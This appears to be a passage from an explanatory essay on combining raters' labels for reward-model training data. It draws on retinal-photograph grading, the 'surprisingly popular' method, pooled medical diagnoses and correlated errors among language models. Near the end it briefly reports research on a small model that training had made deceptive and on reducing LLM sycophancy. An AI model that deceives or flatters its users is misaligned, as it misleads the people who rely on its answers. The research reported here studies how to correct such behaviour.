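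A fair test would need answers independently checked for correctness, because each reward model would have an advantage on labels from its own pool of raters. It should include common lay misconceptions, where the model trained on experts' labels ought to do better, and professional beliefs that later trials overturned, where it might do worse. It would also need a control in which each reward model is trained on labels from one expert and one crowd worker per item, to show how much two models differ because of ordinary variation between raters.

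## Retinal photographs: grading alone, by vote and by discussion

If only one rater in three notices a mistake, a majority vote discards that observation, even if the other two would have agreed once someone pointed it out. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured how much is lost this way when doctors grade photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye.

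Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it in five steps from none to proliferative. Three general ophthalmologists (eye doctors) and three retina specialists, who had further training in this part of the eye, each graded 1,813 usable photographs alone. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted one grade. By these adjudicated grades, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. The table gives each doctor's sensitivity, the share of those 210 that the doctor also graded as moderate or worse.

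| Graders | Each doctor alone | Majority of the three |
|---|---|---|
| General ophthalmologists | 74.9%, 75.2%, 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Retina specialists | 74.4%, 74.6%, 82.1% | 88.1% |

Two of the three specialists caught slightly fewer cases than any of the general ophthalmologists, even though the specialists had helped to set the standard. False alarms were rare in both groups. Voting helped both groups more than the extra training helped most of the specialists. But the specialists' vote still missed 25 of the 210 cases and graded 22 of those as completely healthy. A vote of all six doctors missed 32, so doubling the number of raters did not reduce the number of missed cases.

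A specialist also reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the adjudicated grade. The most common reason, in 36% of cases, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens, which the ophthalmologists had usually taken for disease. In 16%, the doctors disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small bleed, a distinction that can determine whether the disease is graded mild or moderate.

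### What discussion can recover

A grader who has spotted a microaneurysm can tell the others where to look, and they can check the photograph for themselves. Under a majority vote, two of the three have to find it independently. If each grader notices a lesion with probability q, the chances of catching it are

vote: 3q² − 2q³

discussion: 1 − (1 − q)³,

assuming that the graders search independently and always recognise the lesion once someone shows it to them.

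| Chance that each grader notices the lesion | Caught by a vote of three | Caught by discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 78% |
| 10% | 3% | 27% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Discussion therefore helps most with visible evidence that people easily miss but easily recognise once someone points it out, so at least one person must have noticed it. An invented court case in a legal answer is evidence of this kind, because a lawyer who has looked it up can show colleagues that it doesn't exist.

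A belief that everyone in the room holds fails the second condition. Krause's specialists did not discuss photographs on which all three agreed, so a lesion that none of them noticed went into the reference standard as healthy tissue. Every sensitivity in the first table may be too high for this reason. If all three believed that a certain harmless mark was a sign of disease, discussing those photographs would not have helped, because they would have pointed to the mark and agreed about it, as the clinicians in the Chapmans' studies might have agreed about suspicious eyes.

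Some of the specialists' discussions settled a grading convention rather than a fact. For example, they had to agree on whether a photograph with numerous bleeds should be graded moderate or severe, because the written definitions were ambiguous. By the end, all three said they were grading more precisely than doctors usually do in practice.

Discussion can also go wrong if junior doctors defer to a senior one. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* describes a way to limit this. In each round, three radiologists take turns in random order to label an image and write comments on it, without knowing who wrote the other comments. If they still disagree after the last round, a vote decides the label.

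Language models are a poor substitute for the experts in these discussions. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used 336 utterances that two experts had first labelled differently and later agreed on. Simulated discussions between models recovered only about half of the agreed labels, even when the models started from the experts' initial labels. When two models produced the initial labels, they disagreed on 110 utterances. They settled 100 of these by debate, but their answers matched the experts' on only 21.8% of the 110.

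### A small set of adjudicated grades

Adjudicating every training label would cost too much, so Krause and colleagues adjudicated a small set. They trained a neural network on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades, then used 3,737 photographs with adjudicated grades, about 0.22% as many, to choose settings such as image resolution.

The researchers measured the results by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased photograph above a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, AUC rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986 for the new one. But the new model also had sharper images, more training data and a newer design. The researchers did not train an otherwise identical model on ordinary grades, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the adjudicated set.

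The benefit of adjudication for measurement is clearer. A microaneurysm might fill one pixel or less at the old image resolution and about seven at the new, higher one. When the researchers scored models against the specialists' majority vote on mild or worse disease, the higher resolution seemed to add less than a percentage point. Against the adjudicated grades, it raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984. This is probably because models scored against the vote got no credit for finding lesions that the voters had missed.

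A developer comparing reward models could make the same mistake and reject the better one because the test labels miss the errors it has learned to detect. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 0.22% would be 220 items, which is few enough for specialists to discuss one by one but too few to detect a small improvement, so the developer might need more.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes raters can't meet, or the informed ones can't show the others their evidence. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, called the "surprisingly popular" answer.

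Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this tend to realise that many others don't.

In an idealised version with numbers, two-thirds of people vote yes. Everyone knows that 20/21 of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 2/3 would if it weren't, but nobody is certain which is the case. Yes voters are 2/3 confident in their answer, and no voters are 5/6 confident in theirs. Each voter predicts the share of yes votes by averaging the two possibilities, weighted by that confidence:

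yes voters: 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or 86%

no voters: 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7, or 71%.

Voters predict, on average, that 81% will vote yes and 19% will vote no. The actual vote is 67% yes and 33% no, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct.

Giving more weight to confident voters could not solve this problem reliably. Prelec and colleagues constructed a matching example about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina, where the votes and confidence are the same and only the predictions differ. People predict on average that 42% will vote yes. Since 67% do, yes is more popular than predicted, and the method keeps the majority's answer.

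Real people don't calculate like this, but the method still produced 48% fewer errors than a majority vote on questions about state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge questions.

The researchers also tested professionals, asking 25 dermatologists, who averaged 10.5 years of experience, whether 80 photographed skin lesions were benign or malignant. Biopsies had already established the correct answers, so these were outcome labels, like the patients' pain reports in the knee study. The surprisingly popular answers matched the biopsies better than the majority's answers did, though the sample of dermatologists was small.

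In another test, 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers, estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The vote was biased toward low prices because the professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method largely corrected this bias, because it required only about 25% of the votes to class a work as expensive.

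### Why the method needs an informed minority

The method works only if the truth affects how some people vote. Suppose researchers had asked 100 doctors in 1980 whether a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers. If ten had seen good evidence for it and voted yes, while the group predicted on average that 4% would, the method would have chosen the bacterium because yes got more votes than predicted. If nobody had seen any evidence, two might have guessed yes while the group predicted 3%, and the method would have kept stress as the answer.

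A minority can also be surprisingly large because it is misinformed. If ten of the doctors had picked up a mistaken idea from a popular book and their colleagues had expected only four to hold it, the method would have chosen that idea. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer that best fits the available evidence may be wrong when that evidence is misleading.

Later tests on forecasts suggest that the raters' knowledge matters. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020), students predicted American football games and other participants predicted US election races.

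| Forecasters | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, top scorers on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections, people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Elections, top scorers on a knowledge quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |

The differences are small, and the gain among football experts was only two and a half games out of 216. But the method did better than voting among people who had shown their knowledge on a quiz, and worse than voting among people who only said they had it. A developer who tried the method would therefore have a reason to test annotators' expertise instead of relying on self-reports.

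### When pooling doctors' diagnoses helps

According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues analysed more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. They found that a group outperformed its best member only when the members were about equally accurate.

Majority voting improves accuracy when doctors are about equally skilled, but it can do worse than the best doctor when they are not. If three independent doctors are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two 65%, the majority is right only 83% of the time, because the weaker pair can outvote the best doctor. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy* found the same pattern in readings of spine images, and recommends pooling when nobody knows in advance which reader is best. Developers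 often don't know this about new annotators.

*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that groups of non-specialists outperformed individual specialists on written cases in the specialists' own field.

Those doctors gave open-ended diagnoses, which suit pooling better than a choice between two answers does. One of the scoring rules in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* gave a doctor's top diagnosis 1 point, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, then added up the group's points. Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses* reports that accuracy on 1,333 cases rose from 46% for one diagnostician to 76% for ten. With hundreds of possible diagnoses, wrong answers tend to be spread across many options, so a group can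 be right even when most of its members are wrong. In preference data with two answers per item, all the errors fall on the same answer.

### Combining doctors with language models

Pooling diagnoses works best when the sources make different mistakes, and a doctor's mistakes may differ more from a language model's than from another doctor's. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians, covering 2,133 written cases, with those of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate on a separate set of cases.

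Adding one physician improved the accuracy of every model, although four of the five models were better than the average physician. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30–38% of the time and a group of five did 55–65% of the time. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones miss fewer diagnoses, so a physician would probably supply a missed diagnosis in fewer cases today. The reference answers also came from medical professionals, so the study couldn't detect a false belief common in medicine.

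The physicians and models in that study answered separately. The benefit can disappear if doctors see the model's answer before giving their own. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The doctors with access evidently didn't use much of what the model could offer. A developer who collects both answers separately can decide how much weight to give each.

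### Errors that language models share

Replacing the doctors with several models from different companies would be cheaper. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether such models make independent mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard with four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

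Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would share those errors too. Some of the "errors" may also be correct answers, because the questions came from MMLU, which contains some wrong reference answers. When two models both give the true answer to one of those questions, they appear to share a mistake. This problem grows as models improve, because faulty questions make up a larger share of their remaining errors.

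Shared errors still limit a panel of models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but with that many models, some of those answers would have been lucky guesses.

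Shared errors also distort LLM judges' estimates of accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underestimated stronger models because it marked down their correct answers to questions it got wrong. A developer who used such a judge to check an improved model could therefore miss part of the improvement.

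### Which methods have reached preference data

Besides majority voting, Coyne mentions Condorcet ranking as a way to combine raters' preferences. It favours an answer that beats each alternative in a head-to-head vote. With only two answers, the winner is the same as in a majority vote.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested an approach related to the surprisingly popular method on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with language models instead of people as raters. They calculated how often each pair of models agreed across thousands of answers, rather than asking each model to predict the others' choices.

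In their simulation with two options, the original rule was right 79.9% of the time and majority voting 85.1%. The rule can fail because it discounts the votes of raters who usually agree, and good raters usually agree. Suppose two raters are always right and two guess. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied, and the rule picks the wrong answer because it discounts the good raters' votes.

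Ai and colleagues therefore inverted the rule, calculating the expected votes as if each rater had given the opposite answer. On UltraFeedback, the inverted rule matched the dataset's labels 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote of four models and 73.7% for a vote weighted by each model's estimated accuracy. Those labels came from GPT-4, so the figures measure agreement with another model rather than correctness. On exam questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, the weighted vote raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%, so most of the shared errors remained.

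Another approach, peer prediction, rewards an answer for helping to predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, gave an answer the score

log P(another model's answer, given this one) − log P(another model's answer),

where a separate model estimates both probabilities. The idea is that an informed answer reveals more about what others will say than an evasive or deceptive one does. They paired high- and low-scoring answers to make 120,000 comparisons, without human raters, and used them to train a small model that earlier training had made deceptive. This restored most of its lost truthfulness. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies a related scoring rule by Prelec to training against sycophancy.

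Peer prediction rewards a model for reporting what it believes if the other models do the same. If all the models believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, saying so is honest and helps predict the other answers, so training would not correct the mistake.

A developer could use the original surprisingly popular method with human annotators by also asking them, for each comparison, what share of other raters will choose the same answer. Several people would have to rate each item, which costs more than a single judgment. The extra question makes most sense when one answer contains a factual error that a few annotators might recognise. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators also disagree about whether a model should have refused a request and which of two reasonable readings of a vague question it should have answered. On such items, a surprisingly popular choice may show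 only that more annotators share a taste than their colleagues expected.
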